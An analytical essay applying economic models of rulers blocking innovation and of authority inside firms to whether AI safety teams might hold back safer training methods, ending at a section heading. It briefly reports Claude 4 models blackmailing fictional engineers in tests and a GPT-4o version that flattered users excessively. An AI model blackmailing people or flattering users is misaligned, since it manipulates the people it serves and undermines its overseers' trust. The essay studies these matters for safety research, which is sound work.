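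Acemoglu (2003), in *Why not a political Coase theorem?*, argues that the Coase theorem doesn't extend to politics because contracts need an enforcer, usually the state. A ruler who stays in power can't make a binding promise to leave the new wealth alone, since no court can enforce it against the ruler. As in the 2006 model, the citizens can also break any promise to a ruler who has lost power. Acemoglu calls this a double commitment problem.

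Comin and Hobijn find a similar obstacle between industries. The old industry would need its compensation before the new one exists, when there is nobody to pay it. A wealthy backer could borrow the money, but the new producers would have no reason to take on that debt. A promise to pay later would not help either, because by then the old industry would have lost its influence.

Some laboratory evidence supports the mechanism. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports an experiment in which players reached better collective outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if doing so meant redistributing political power. Laboratory players don't risk exile or execution, so the experiment is better evidence about the logic of commitment than about how a real monarch would weigh an offer.

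Acemoglu accepts that parties who deal with each other repeatedly can sustain some promises, because each can punish a breach later. A deposed ruler can't punish anyone, but rulers can avoid relying on promises by keeping some power as compensation, such as seats in an upper house that can veto laws. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right about Britain and Germany, the landowners there secured something of this kind.

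### Railways in Russia and Austria

The historical argument starts from Paul Bairoch's index of industrial output per person, which sets Britain in 1900 at 100. The table also gives the length of railway in 1850 where Acemoglu and Robinson report it.

| Country | Index, 1800 | Index, 1860 | Index, 1913 | Railway in 1850 (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 16 | 64 | 115 | 9,797 |
| United States | 9 | 21 | 126 | 14,518 |
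| Germany | 8 | 15 | 85 | 5,856 |
| Austria-Hungary | 7 | 11 | 32 | 1,357 |
| Russia | 6 | 8 | 20 | 501 |
| Spain | 7 | 11 | 22 | – |
| Japan | 7 | 7 | 20 | – |

Nicholas I of Russia came to the throne in 1825 amid a failed revolt by army officers, the Decembrists. Acemoglu and Robinson write that Russia built only one railway line during his thirty-year reign, and they quote historians who regard this as deliberate. One of them, Paul Gregory, says the state feared that factories would concentrate revolutionary workers in the cities, that railways would let those workers move about, and that schooling would turn people against the monarchy.

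Policy changed after Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856. Nicholas's successor, Alexander II, freed the serfs, brought in a Western legal system and began building railways on a large scale, probably because the defeat had shown how vulnerable a backward country was. Industry then grew rapidly, and so did unrest in the cities, which culminated in the revolution of 1905, so the earlier fears had some basis.

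In Austria, Francis I refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", in the words of the historian Jerome Blum. Austria got its first line only after Francis died in 1835. Acemoglu and Robinson add that the government under Metternich kept the same policies until the revolution of 1848, after which the state emancipated the peasants and began to promote industry.

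Acemoglu and Robinson's own railway figures fit that last claim badly. If the empire had no line before 1835, it built 1,357 km in fifteen years, only two of them after the revolution. A government as afraid of railways as Francis had been would presumably have allowed fewer. Acemoglu and Robinson also describe state opposition as the consensus explanation for Austria's slow growth, but the historians they quote on the emperor's motives wrote between 1943 and 1973, so those quotations are weak evidence of a consensus in 2006.

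Still, the statements about motive are the best evidence in the article, because they concern the reason for refusing. The index can't show this reason. Spain had the same scores as Austria-Hungary in 1800 and 1860, and Acemoglu and Robinson describe no Spanish ruler who kept industry out. The timing of growth fits their argument a little better. Between 1860 and 1913, after the changes of policy, output per person rose about 2.5 times in Russia and 2.9 times in Austria-Hungary, against 1.8 times in Britain, but it also doubled in Spain.

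Even when a ruler clearly states his fear, there is some doubt about whose welfare he has in mind. Acemoglu discusses a rival theory that leaders choose bad policies because they are sincerely wrong about what is good for their country. An emperor who remembered the French Revolution could have believed that another revolution would ruin his subjects, and he would then have refused the railway as firmly as an emperor who cared only about his throne.

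### Countries whose rulers let industry in

The landowners who dominated British politics are the main example of an elite that accepted economic losses because its power was safe. They did not resist industrialisation, even though it eventually reduced the value of their land. In 1846 Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, the tariffs that had kept grain prices high. The House of Lords protected landed interests until after 1906, so Acemoglu and Robinson give Britain a high incumbency advantage, μ.

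British landowners weren't clearly losing money while Britain industrialized. Acemoglu and Robinson report that land rents and prices rose in real terms during the first half of the nineteenth century and fell only from the 1870s. Many aristocrats also had money in trade. A landowner with rising rents and shares in a shipping business has no economic reason to oppose factories, so we can't use the British case to determine whether loss of power or loss of income matters more.

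The two articles give different accounts of Germany. In 2000, Acemoglu and Robinson wrote that landed groups there did not try to block industrialisation. In 2006, they quoted historians who describe the Junkers, the landed nobility of eastern Prussia, as firmly opposed to industry in their region during the first half of the nineteenth century, and the Prussian state as suspicious of railways. In the 2006 account, the Junkers changed their minds once an alliance with industrialists, the coalition of "Iron and Rye", had secured their position. Prussia held 17 of the 58 votes in the upper house, and from the 1870s tariffs protected the Junkers' grain. This is a good example of a group being compensated by keeping its power. However, Germany already had 5,856 km of railway in 1850, before the alliance. Perhaps the lines ran mostly through places where the Junkers had little say, but Acemoglu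 and Robinson don't examine this.

Acemoglu and Robinson put the United States at the opposite end of the scale from Britain. They give it a low μ because its elites were weak and many people took part in politics, but they say little more about it.

In Japan, the Tokugawa shogunate, a military government that relied on large landowners, had almost prohibited overseas trade. An American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853, eleven years after Britain defeated China in the Opium War, and Japan's leaders concluded that they had to modernise or suffer a similar defeat. The shogunate fell in 1868. The new government stripped the great lords of their powers, left much of industry to a few wealthy families close to the state, and adopted a Prussian-style constitution with an upper house reserved largely for the ruling elite. Acemoglu and Robinson interpret this as a government industrialising while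 keeping its risk of replacement low. The shogunate's fall also fits their theory, because the drive to modernise had begun while it was still in power.

### Fitting the model to the cases

All these interpretations depend on where each country sits on the scale of μ, which nobody measured independently. The model predicts adoption at both ends of the scale, so a country that industrialised can be placed at whichever end seems closer. Russia could also be placed at more than one point. The tsar appointed every minister and could veto any policy, which suggests he was far more entrenched than any British landowner. Acemoglu and Robinson treat him as only partly secure, because he feared revolution. They may be right, but their main evidence that he was insecure is the resistance to industry that his insecurity is supposed to explain.

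They can also draw on other factors. Serfdom gave Russian and Austrian landowners high rents, poor schooling reduced the gains from industry, and foreign threats could tip the balance towards reform. With this many factors and only six countries, almost any pattern would fit. The Crimean defeat lowers μ in one passage, by weakening the monarchy at home, and is an external threat in another. These readings aren't equivalent, because in the model a fall in μ can also lead a previously secure ruler to start blocking.

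Acemoglu and Robinson call their interpretations "necessarily speculative" and ask for quantitative measures of political competition and of elites' attitudes to technology. Leonida and colleagues' test of economic reforms partly met the need for a measure of political competition, but for a period that began in 1980.

Arslanov (2016) makes a more general criticism in *Geography, Institutions and the Roots of Global Inequality*, accusing Acemoglu and Robinson of systematic bias in how they choose and read historical cases. His targets are mostly in their popular book *Why Nations Fail*. One is the example of William Lee, who invented a knitting machine in 1589. Elizabeth I refused him a patent, saying that the machine would turn her subjects into beggars. Arslanov points out that the book leaves out Lee's later move to France, where he set up a workshop in Rouen at Henry IV's invitation,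 and his son's return to London, where the son started a successful business. Arslanov accepts that Elizabeth feared unrest, but argues that her refusal had much less effect than the book implies, because an inventor in a Europe of competing states could go elsewhere. He doesn't discuss the Russian and Austrian railways in this argument.

### A statistical test of lobbying

Comin and Hobijn sought more systematic evidence than anecdotes. In their theory, producers who depend on an old technology pay legislators to regulate the new one heavily. Legislators accept if the payment outweighs the legal risk and the danger of losing office. Honest courts and free elections should therefore speed up the spread of technologies that displace an existing industry, but not of those that displace none.

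They tested this on 20 technologies in 23 advanced economies over about two centuries. Telephones, cars and steamships counted as having a close predecessor, while newspapers, telegrams and personal computers did not. Compared with the other group, technologies with a predecessor spread more slowly under military rule, in less democratic countries, where courts were less effective, and where legislatures had more freedom to act, though this last result was only weakly significant. Comparing the two groups helps rule out other explanations. Poverty, for instance, should slow the spread of telegrams as well as telephones, so it can't easily explain a gap between them.

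Comin and Hobijn had no direct measure of lobbying and had to judge for themselves which technologies had a close predecessor. They rated each country's courts using an average for 1980 to 1983, then applied that rating to data going back two hundred years.

The findings favour the vested-interests theory that Acemoglu and Robinson had played down. They don't refute the political replacement effect, because the test doesn't measure how far a technology weakens the people in power. Here, fear of losing office instead discourages legislators from blocking a technology, because voters punish them for doing so. In the 2006 model, the threat a technology poses to the ruler's position can outweigh that deterrent.

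The lobbying explanation doesn't cover railways. Comin and Hobijn class them as having no close predecessor, since canals needed navigable rivers and horse-drawn coaches were no real competition. By their theory, then, no industry had much reason to pay Nicholas or Francis to keep railways out. Fear of revolution would explain the emperors' resistance. A shortage of money or engineers could explain why so few lines existed, but not why Francis turned down a plan that someone had already drawn up and brought to him.

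## Applying the model to a safety team

No safety team can reject a training method on its own authority, the way Francis I could reject a railway. To see whether a team could still hold a method back for a similar reason, we need to find a counterpart inside a company for each term in the 2006 model.

### Counterparts for the model's terms

| In the model | At an AI developer | Where the fit is loose |
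|---|---|---|
| Ruler | The team, or its leader, in charge of the current safety training method | Executives supervise a team every day |
| Citizens | The executives who decide who leads safety work | Executives want revenue as well as safety |
| Challengers | Other teams, new hires, inventors of rival methods | Some of them don't want the job |
| Output (A) | How safe the models are at a given level of usefulness | Safety has no agreed unit |
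| Gain from adoption (α) | The factor by which the new method multiplies that safety | Staff can only estimate it, and adoption costs money |
| Tax revenue | Staff, chips and credit that come with safer models | No team collects a fixed share |
| Incumbency advantage (μ) | What it would cost, on average, to put someone else in charge after the change: lost knowledge, delays, resignations | Executives judge this cost by guesswork |
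| Erosion factor (γ) | How many times higher that cost is if the company keeps the current method | Depends on who would run the new method |
| Rent (R) | Benefits of the post that don't grow with safety, such as a title or a committee seat | Some of them survive the loss of the post |
| External threat | A competitor with safer models, a regulator, a lawsuit | These threaten the whole company, not the team in particular |

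Two of the differences between the model and a safety team change the results. First, a richer country always means a richer ruler in the model, but safer models don't always mean a larger safety team. Executives might reward the improvement with more staff, or decide that the problem is under control and move staff elsewhere. With a 10 percent gain and μ at 0.2, a team that gets nothing extra from safer models would block once γ exceeded 1.5, whereas the ruler blocked only above 1.85.

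The other difference makes blocking less likely. A ruler who loses power gets nothing afterward, but a displaced researcher usually keeps a salary and can move to another team or company. At μ = 0.2 and γ = 2, declining was worth 0.80 to the ruler and adopting 0.77. If a removed ruler kept 30 percent of the position's value, both choices would be worth 0.86, and a ruler who kept more than that would adopt.

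### The hypothesis in six premises

For a safety team to block a safer training method, in the sense of keeping it out to protect the team's own position, all of the following must be true:

1. *The new method is safer than the current one.* This is false if the benefit disappears in large models, or if the method reduces one harm and increases another by as much.
2. *The team has reason to think so.* This is false if the only favourable tests used small models or stand-ins for the real danger, and the team has good grounds to distrust them.
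3. *Adopting the method would weaken the team's position.* This is false if the same team would run the new method, or if the company would add it and keep the old one.
4. *The team cares about its position enough to give up the benefit.* This is false if its members would accept a smaller role in exchange for safer models, or have equally good jobs to go to.
5. *The team can affect the decision.* This is false if executives or training engineers choose methods without consulting it.
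6. *Nobody overrides the team.* This is false if an executive hears the objection and adopts the method anyway.

An argument with six premises can be weak even when each one is plausible. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be only about one in four.

The fourth premise is more demanding than it looks, because the model's ruler cares only about income, while most people on a safety team presumably care about safety. At μ = 0.2 in the worked example, blocking gains the ruler only 3 percent of the position's value, and it keeps the innovation out except in the one case in five where the citizens install a new ruler. A team facing the same choice would adopt the method if having it in use were worth even 4 percent as much to its members as their position. At μ = 0.3, where the incentive to block is strongest, that threshold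 is 12 percent. Stronger erosion also raises the threshold, to 23 percent with γ at 4 and μ at 0.2.

These figures assume that the members see safety and their own position as separate. Members who believe that only their team prevents reckless releases could defend their position for the sake of safety, and would feel no conflict between the two.

### A hypothetical case: from human feedback to data filtering

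In another example with the hypothetical team that runs a company's human-feedback training, a researcher proposes moving most of the company's safety work into filtering pretraining data. The proposal is also hypothetical, but the evidence the team and the researcher would argue about is real.

Safety behaviour learned in fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) can be fragile, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The dangerous knowledge remains in the model, and anyone who gets past the refusals can use it. Filtering the training data is meant to keep that knowledge out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on dual-use biology from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on up to 300 million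 tokens (words or pieces of words) about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with existing post-training safeguards. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing power as training, and it didn't harm the models' unrelated abilities.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent fraction was only about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew, though the largest had just 1.8 billion weights.

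Other results are less encouraging. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the filter removed about a third of the accuracy above chance. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, a serious limitation for a model that can search the web. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds that a model can produce unsafe behaviour by combining and generalising from entirely safe training text.

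For some harms, filtering also seems to work less well than adding documents. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in several thousand invented scenarios. A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time, and removing most discussion of AI from the text reduced this to 31 percent. Leaving the text unfiltered and adding synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well, which made up about 1 percent of the total, reduced it to 9 percent.

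The size of α depends on the developer. A company that publishes its weights can't stop users from retraining the model, so filtering might easily double its protection. The 2006 model implies that nobody blocks an improvement that large. A company that keeps its weights private and monitors conversations would gain less from filtering, so its human-feedback team is more likely to block it.

Acemoglu and Robinson gave three reasons why an innovation might weaken a ruler, and each can be applied to this team. One was that innovation enriches rivals. If the pretraining team runs the filter, it gets the credit, the computing power and eventually a seat in launch meetings. A safety department can prevent this by taking on the work itself. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* describes a team within the company's Safety Systems department that designs ways of curating data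 and works with other safety teams to "unify pre- and post-training risk reduction". The department as a whole then has little to fear, but its human-feedback team could still lose staff to the team working on pretraining.

The argument that innovation makes threats harder to locate applies less well to a safety team. An experienced human-feedback team knows where its method tends to fail, perhaps on a few kinds of jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training), and can assign its best people to those problems. After a switch to filtering, the embarrassing failures will have other sources, such as a gap in the filter that nobody notices until the model is finished. The team would have to spread the same people over many possible problems. But unlike a ruler facing a rebellion, the team may well get a grace period in which executives forgive failures during the first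 year of a new method.

Selection is probably the strongest of the three, since executives chose this team to run human feedback, not to filter text. But some of its skills may still be useful. For their filter, Chen and colleagues chose an adapted "constitutional classifier", a model trained to recognise harmful material from a written list of rules. Anthropic's safeguards researchers had developed the technique to defend finished models against jailbreaks (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). A team that already builds such classifiers would have a head start in filtering.

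In the model, the team's reaction depends mostly on γ, which depends on how the company divides work among its teams. Handing the filter to the pretraining team could raise γ above 1.85, while leaving it with the human-feedback team would keep γ close to 1. Nobody has measured these quantities at a real company, so the numbers only illustrate how much an executive could change by assigning the work differently.

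In practice, developers often avoid the choice by combining methods. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer that filtered the pretraining data, trained a separate "teacher" model on safety, and merged the teacher's behaviour into the final product. Tice and colleagues present their method as a complement to post-training, and their results support this. When they gave all their models the same post-training and instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI still chose the misaligned action only 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model.

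Something close to the hypothetical case has happened at Anthropic, and the staff involved didn't resist. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models had blackmailed fictional engineers in tests. They concluded that the company's safety training, then mostly human-feedback data from ordinary chats, had left gaps. They then trained models on documents that resembled pretraining text, including material about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems. In one experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. Anthropic now uses such documents together with example conversations and reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that safety staff will criticise their own company's method in public, but weaker evidence about how they would behave under threat, because the old method stayed in use.

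Moving safety work earlier in training can coincide with a leader's departure. The technology news site The Next Web reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems since 2024, left as the company merged safety into its research organisation. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told employees it was important for safety work to be "integrated with frontier-model development". Nothing in that account suggests that Heidecke opposed the merger, but a safety leader elsewhere might conclude from it that integration is risky for people in that position.

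### Which teams should resist, and which improvements

Applied to companies, the model predicts that weak teams and secure teams adopt new methods, while partly secure teams resist them. A weak team is one that executives could easily replace even under the current method, and a secure team might be one led by a founder of the company. The concern is a team whose position is strong but not fully secure and depends mainly on its mastery of the current method.

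Many safety teams look weak by this standard. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023, promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power, and dissolved it in May 2024. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, which OpenAI denies. If executives can dissolve a team this easily, its μ is low and the model predicts that the team will welcome better methods. People who have watched colleagues lose their teams may feel otherwise, but the model doesn't account for anxiety that exceeds the actual odds.

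The model also predicts that teams will block small improvements more readily than large ones. With γ at 2, the range of μ in which the incumbent blocks shrinks as the gain grows:

| Improvement | The incumbent blocks when μ is between |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.08 and 0.45 |
| 10 percent | 0.17 and 0.41 |
| 15 percent | 0.26 and 0.37 |
| 20 percent | never |

In this model, a safety team would rarely block a method that made models dramatically safer, but it might block small improvements. Any single decision would therefore usually do little harm. The harm could still add up over several years, because safety training may improve mainly through small steps. The prediction is also hard to test, because small improvements are the ones that honest researchers are most likely to doubt.

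If new leaders behave like the model's new rulers, who always adopt, companies should tend to change their training methods soon after they change leaders. An outsider could check this against public announcements, although executives sometimes appoint a new leader because they have already decided to change the method.

The rent in the model also plausibly corresponds to the benefits of a team leader's post, such as a seat on a powerful committee. If two teams are equally secure but only one leader has such a seat, that leader has more to protect and should resist more.

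The model's prediction about external threats does not apply well to a safety team. An invasion removes the ruler, but executives may respond to a lawsuit or a public failure by giving the safety team more staff. A crisis could then leave the team stronger, so the threat of one would give it no selfish reason to adopt a better method beforehand.

### Who the incumbent really is

All of this assumes that a safety team owns the current method. That is often doubtful for human feedback, because the same training also determines how helpful and pleasant the assistant is. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality* (2025) describes how OpenAI moved its Model Behavior team, roughly 14 researchers who shaped how its models treat people, into the Post Training team, a larger research group responsible for improving models after pretraining. If filtering displaced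 human feedback at a company organised like this, the research group would have more to lose than any safety team, and more influence to block the change.

The engineers who run pretraining have the most direct power over filtering, since they control the text. The stricter of the two filters that O'Brien and colleagues tried removed more than 8 percent of the pretraining documents, and the engineers would have to answer for any loss of general ability. But filtering would also add to their responsibilities and make them harder to replace. If they opposed it, they would do so because of its drawbacks, not to protect their positions, so their opposition wouldn't count as blocking.

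Product teams and executives can overrule everyone else. In April 2025, OpenAI was choosing an update to its GPT-4o model. Users preferred a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The Model Behavior team gave HH what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which internal experts spend time with a model before launch. The team found it too sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too much. The Decoder writes that management released it anyway to favour engagement, then withdrew it shortly afterwards when users complained.

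The people responsible for the model's behaviour were right in this case, but they were overruled. The decision concerned a release, not a training method, and the reported motive was growth. Still, an executive whose standing depends on the number of daily users could have a personal reason to resist a training method that makes the assistant less flattering. That would be the political replacement effect with the executive as the incumbent and the board as the citizens. It would be more dangerous than having a safety team as the incumbent, because an executive can refuse to adopt the method.

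Inventors have a different stake, because a researcher known for a technique loses some reputation when a better one appears, even if no manager takes anything away. Many inventors work at universities or other companies and have no say in the decision, so the risk of blocking is greatest where an inventor also manages the team that uses the technique. *Constitutional Classifiers* provides a counterexample. Mrinank Sharma, Ethan Perez and Jan Leike co-wrote both that paper and, in the same year, the filtering experiment by Chen and colleagues. Perfect filtering would have made classifiers for weapons-related requests largely unnecessary. They helped test the rival method and published a favourable result, although publishing an experiment is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a safeguard they run.

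### Sole control and a known gain

The model assumes that the ruler alone decides whether to adopt the innovation, which is one of the two assumptions that fit a safety team worst. A safety team can advise against a method or supply discouraging information, but executives can adopt it without the team's consent.

This makes opposition a gamble. Suppose the team's objection has an even chance of keeping the method out. At μ = 0.2 in the worked example, a successful objection is worth 3 percent of the position's value. If the objection fails, the company adopts the method, and the team may lose standing for having opposed something its superiors wanted. If that loss would exceed 3 percent of the position's value, the team does better to support the method from the start. Open opposition therefore makes sense mainly for a team that expects to win or would lose a great deal from adoption.

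The other assumption is that everyone knows how large the gain is. In the model, citizens punish a ruler who declines an innovation because they know how much they would have gained. But executives often learn how good a safety method is from the safety team itself. If they don't know about the gain, they have no extra reason to replace a team that declines the method, and that team's chance of staying rises from ½ + γμ − (α − 1) to ½ + γμ.

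With a 10 percent improvement and γ at 2, this change alone extends the range of μ in which the incumbent blocks from 0.17–0.41 to 0.06–0.41. At μ = 0.1, a team with well-informed executives adopts the method, but a team with uninformed executives blocks it, because declining is worth 0.70 and adopting 0.66. Even a 30 percent improvement, which no incumbent blocks when the gain is common knowledge, may now be blocked when μ is between about 0.21 and 0.27. The prediction that weak teams adopt is therefore much less reliable inside a company than in the model, unless someone other than the team can tell the executives what the method is worth.

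The team may not know this either. O'Brien and colleagues trained models far smaller than a leading developer's, as did Rathi and Radford. A human-feedback team that rejected filtering because nobody had shown that it works at full scale might be making a mistake, but it would have no clear reason to think the method safer. The second premise would then be false, even if the team had a lot to lose.

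## How a team without a veto can hold a method back

Executives can overrule a safety team, so a team that wants to protect its position has to persuade them to hold the method back. Its chances depend mostly on how much the executives themselves know about the method. An executive who has read the experiments can judge an objection on its merits, but one who has little time to consider it will probably take the team's word for it.

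### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. People with formal authority often have little real authority. For example, shareholders have limited control over a company's board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

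In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike until someone investigates them, and some would be disastrous, so neither wants to choose blindly. The superior has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, and the subordinate has probability e. Each can raise their own probability by putting in more effort.

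A superior who knows how the projects compare picks the best one for the company, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate knows, the subordinate recommends a personal favourite, and the superior accepts it because it is usually decent for the company too and the alternative is to do nothing. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e, where E and e are the superior's and the subordinate's chances of finding out how the projects compare. If an executive has a 20 percent chance of working out which safety method is best and the safety team has a 90 percent chance, the team's recommendation determines the choice 72 percent of the time.

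The subordinate also chooses which findings to pass on. A team that knows a rival method works can recommend something else and leave that method out of its report, without having to argue against it. The model fits an AI developer only loosely, since it allows one project at a time and developers often combine methods.

An executive who trusts the team has less reason to check its work. Let B be the value of the best project to the company, c the fraction of B that the company can expect from the subordinate's favourite project, and e the probability that the subordinate has identified that favourite. An uninformed superior gets ceB on average, so being informed is worth (1 − ce)B. If e is 0.9, this gain is 0.19B when c is 0.9 and 0.55B when c is 0.5. Executives therefore scrutinise a team with a good record less, which would make it easier for the team to get an occasional self-serving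 recommendation approved.

Superiors investigate each matter less when they are overloaded or in a hurry. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior makes only a cursory check when a product will soon be obsolete, because checking uses up part of the product's short life. AI developers replace their models every few months, so this probably applies to many decisions about post-training. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a firm does best to overload its managers somewhat. Managers with time to check everything would often overrule their subordinates, who would expect this and stop looking for good projects. Executives who leave safety methods to the safety team may therefore be acting sensibly, even if they know they will sometimes get a worse method.

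Executives regain control when they have their own information. OpenAI's management had data on users' preferences when it overruled the Model Behavior team about GPT-4o. It is much harder to quantify how safe a training method will make a future model, so a team's opinion probably counts for more on that question.

A team can also try to keep executives uninformed. In the model, the subordinate may know something that would make the superior's own investigation easier. If a team expects to get half of what it wants when the executive decides, and has a 90 percent chance of identifying the option it likes best, it does better to withhold that information. If it expected the executive's choice to suit it almost perfectly, it would share the information.

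*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the concept of real authority to AI systems that advise managers. A system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire it even though a manager signs off on the decision. If a developer has a model write its comparison of two training methods, some of the safety team's influence may pass to whoever sets up that model.

### Why executives can't ignore interested advice

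An influence activity is an employee's effort to sway a superior's decision in the employee's own interest. Milgrom (1988) explains in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities and Efficient Organization Design* that contracts usually don't compensate employees for decisions the company makes after hiring them. When changing jobs is difficult, employees lose out if a decision makes their jobs worse, so they spend working time trying to prevent it. Safety researchers who can easily move to another developer have less reason to do this.

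Milgrom and Roberts (1988), in *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations*, assume that the only people with the information needed for a decision have a personal stake in it. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) argue that ignoring anyone with a stake, or punishing attempts at influence, often fails because executives can't commit to it. For example, executives may promise to promote the most productive worker, but when a post falls vacant they will want the candidate with the best qualifications. Workers who foresee this spend their time polishing their credentials.

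In the same way, an AI executive could announce that the human-feedback team will have no say on data filtering. But if the team then presented a test in which filtered models behaved badly, the executive would be foolish to ignore it. The team knows this, so it has a reason to look for such a test.

Finding real faults in a rival method is useful, whatever the motive. But the team does harm if it reports the faults and omits the successes, or if it spends months looking for faults when it could have been making models safer. Milgrom and Roberts count both the resulting bad decisions and the wasted effort as influence costs.

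Their example of an organisation that can't correct for slanted advice is the US Congress, which relies on the armed forces for information about military spending. Congress knows the services may slant what they report, but it can't tell how much of a request comes from rivalry between the services, personal ambition or real concern for national security. An executive listening to a safety team's doubts about a new method has much the same difficulty.

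Some of the slant may also be unintentional. In a 1963 passage quoted by Corgnet, Martin and colleagues, the organisation theorists Richard Cyert and James March expected that when different parts of a firm hold different information, bias would come both from deliberate manipulation and from differences in how those parts see things. A team that has spent three years repairing the failures of human feedback will know how much those repairs achieved, and may sincerely underrate a method it has never used.

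Companies can limit influence activities by keeping staff with a stake in a decision away from it, or by changing the criteria for the decision. Pay can also help, though Milgrom and Roberts conclude that a well-designed organisation uses it only as a last resort. Every remedy has a drawback. For example, a developer that excluded its safety team from choosing safety methods would lose the judgement of the people best able to spot a bad one.

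Milgrom recommends limiting managers' discretion over decisions that matter a great deal to employees but little to the organisation. Powell, in *An Influence-cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, finds that rigid practices that look inefficient can be a good response to lobbying. A developer might therefore refuse to reconsider its training method for a gain of only 5 percent, because each review would set several teams fighting over staff and chips. To an outsider, this would look the same as a team blocking small improvements.

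### A biased reviewer who is still worth consulting

Even an executive who knows that a team is biased can be wrong to stop listening to it. The following example, with invented numbers, shows why.

In a simple example, half of all proposed safety methods are good. A good method is worth 10, a bad one is worth nothing, and adopting either costs 4. A reviewer from the safety team can tell which are good. The reviewer rejects every bad method and, to protect the team, 40 percent of the good ones. The executive knows all these figures but can't tell good methods from bad.

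Out of 100 proposals, the reviewer rejects 50 bad methods and 20 good ones. A rejected method therefore has a 20 in 70 chance of being good, or about 0.29. Adopting it would bring in 2.9 on average and cost 4, so the executive declines. The reviewer approves the other 30 methods, and each yields 6 after costs. That averages 1.8 across all 100 proposals, whereas adopting everything without a review would average 1.0.

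The executive loses 1.2 per proposal compared with having an honest reviewer, but would lose more by ignoring the biased one. The reviewer can go further before the executive stops listening:

| Share of good methods the reviewer rejects | Chance that a rejected method is good | Executive's response to a rejection | Average gain per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0 | declines | 3.0 |
| 20 percent | 0.17 | declines | 2.4 |
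| 40 percent | 0.29 | declines | 1.8 |
| 60 percent | 0.38 | declines | 1.2 |
| 80 percent | 0.44 | adopts anyway | 1.0 |

A reviewer who rejects more than two thirds of the good methods has no influence left, so even a selfish reviewer has to approve some methods that threaten the team.

Large improvements are harder to block here, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. If a good method were worth more than 14, the executive would adopt it even after the reviewer rejected it, because a 0.29 chance of such a gain would cover the cost. The executive would also override the reviewer if a good method were worth 10, as before, and the executive thought that more than five eighths of all proposals were good.

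The example assumes that the executive knows how often the reviewer rejects good methods but not which ones. Suppose instead that 40 percent of proposals would shrink the reviewer's team, that these are as likely to be good as any others, and that the reviewer rejects them all. An executive who can recognise these proposals learns nothing from their rejection. Each still has an even chance of being good, so it is worth adopting, since 5 is more than 4. The reviewer therefore blocks none of them, and the average gain rises to 2.2.

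Milgrom and Roberts make the same point more generally, arguing that decision-makers can sometimes undo a distortion if they understand the motives behind it. Executives at an AI developer often could, because it takes no expertise in machine learning to see that a human-feedback team may lose work to data filtering. But understanding the motive is enough only if the method looks worth adopting without a review. If adoption cost 6 instead of 4, an untested method would lose 1 on average, and the executive would decline it unless someone trustworthy vouched for it. A team could then block an expensive method just by withholding its support.

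The executive could also pay for a second opinion. In the original example, a perfectly reliable test of a rejected method would be worth up to 1.7, the 0.29 chance that the method is good times the gain of 6. Small experiments might cost less than that, but a full-scale test could cost more than the method is likely to be worth.

An easier check is to let the method's supporters argue back. *Behavioural feasible set* cites work by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole showing that advocates supply selective information, but that competition between them limits this because the losing side can appeal. AI developers' published procedures include no obvious way to appeal, though a researcher can presumably write to the chief executive.

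A safety team can also be biased in favour of a new method. *Dysmemic Pressure* (2025) describes Canice Prendergast's 1993 theory of "yes men". When a boss evaluates staff by personal judgment, someone whose findings contradict the boss's beliefs risks looking incompetent, so staff report what the boss already thinks. A safety team whose chief executive is enthusiastic about data filtering would then have a reason to praise it, even if the team expected filtering to shrink its staff. If the executive preferred the existing method, the team could both please the executive and protect itself by criticising filtering. Blocking should therefore be easiest when executives favour the existing method or have no opinion.

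### The football makers of Sialkot

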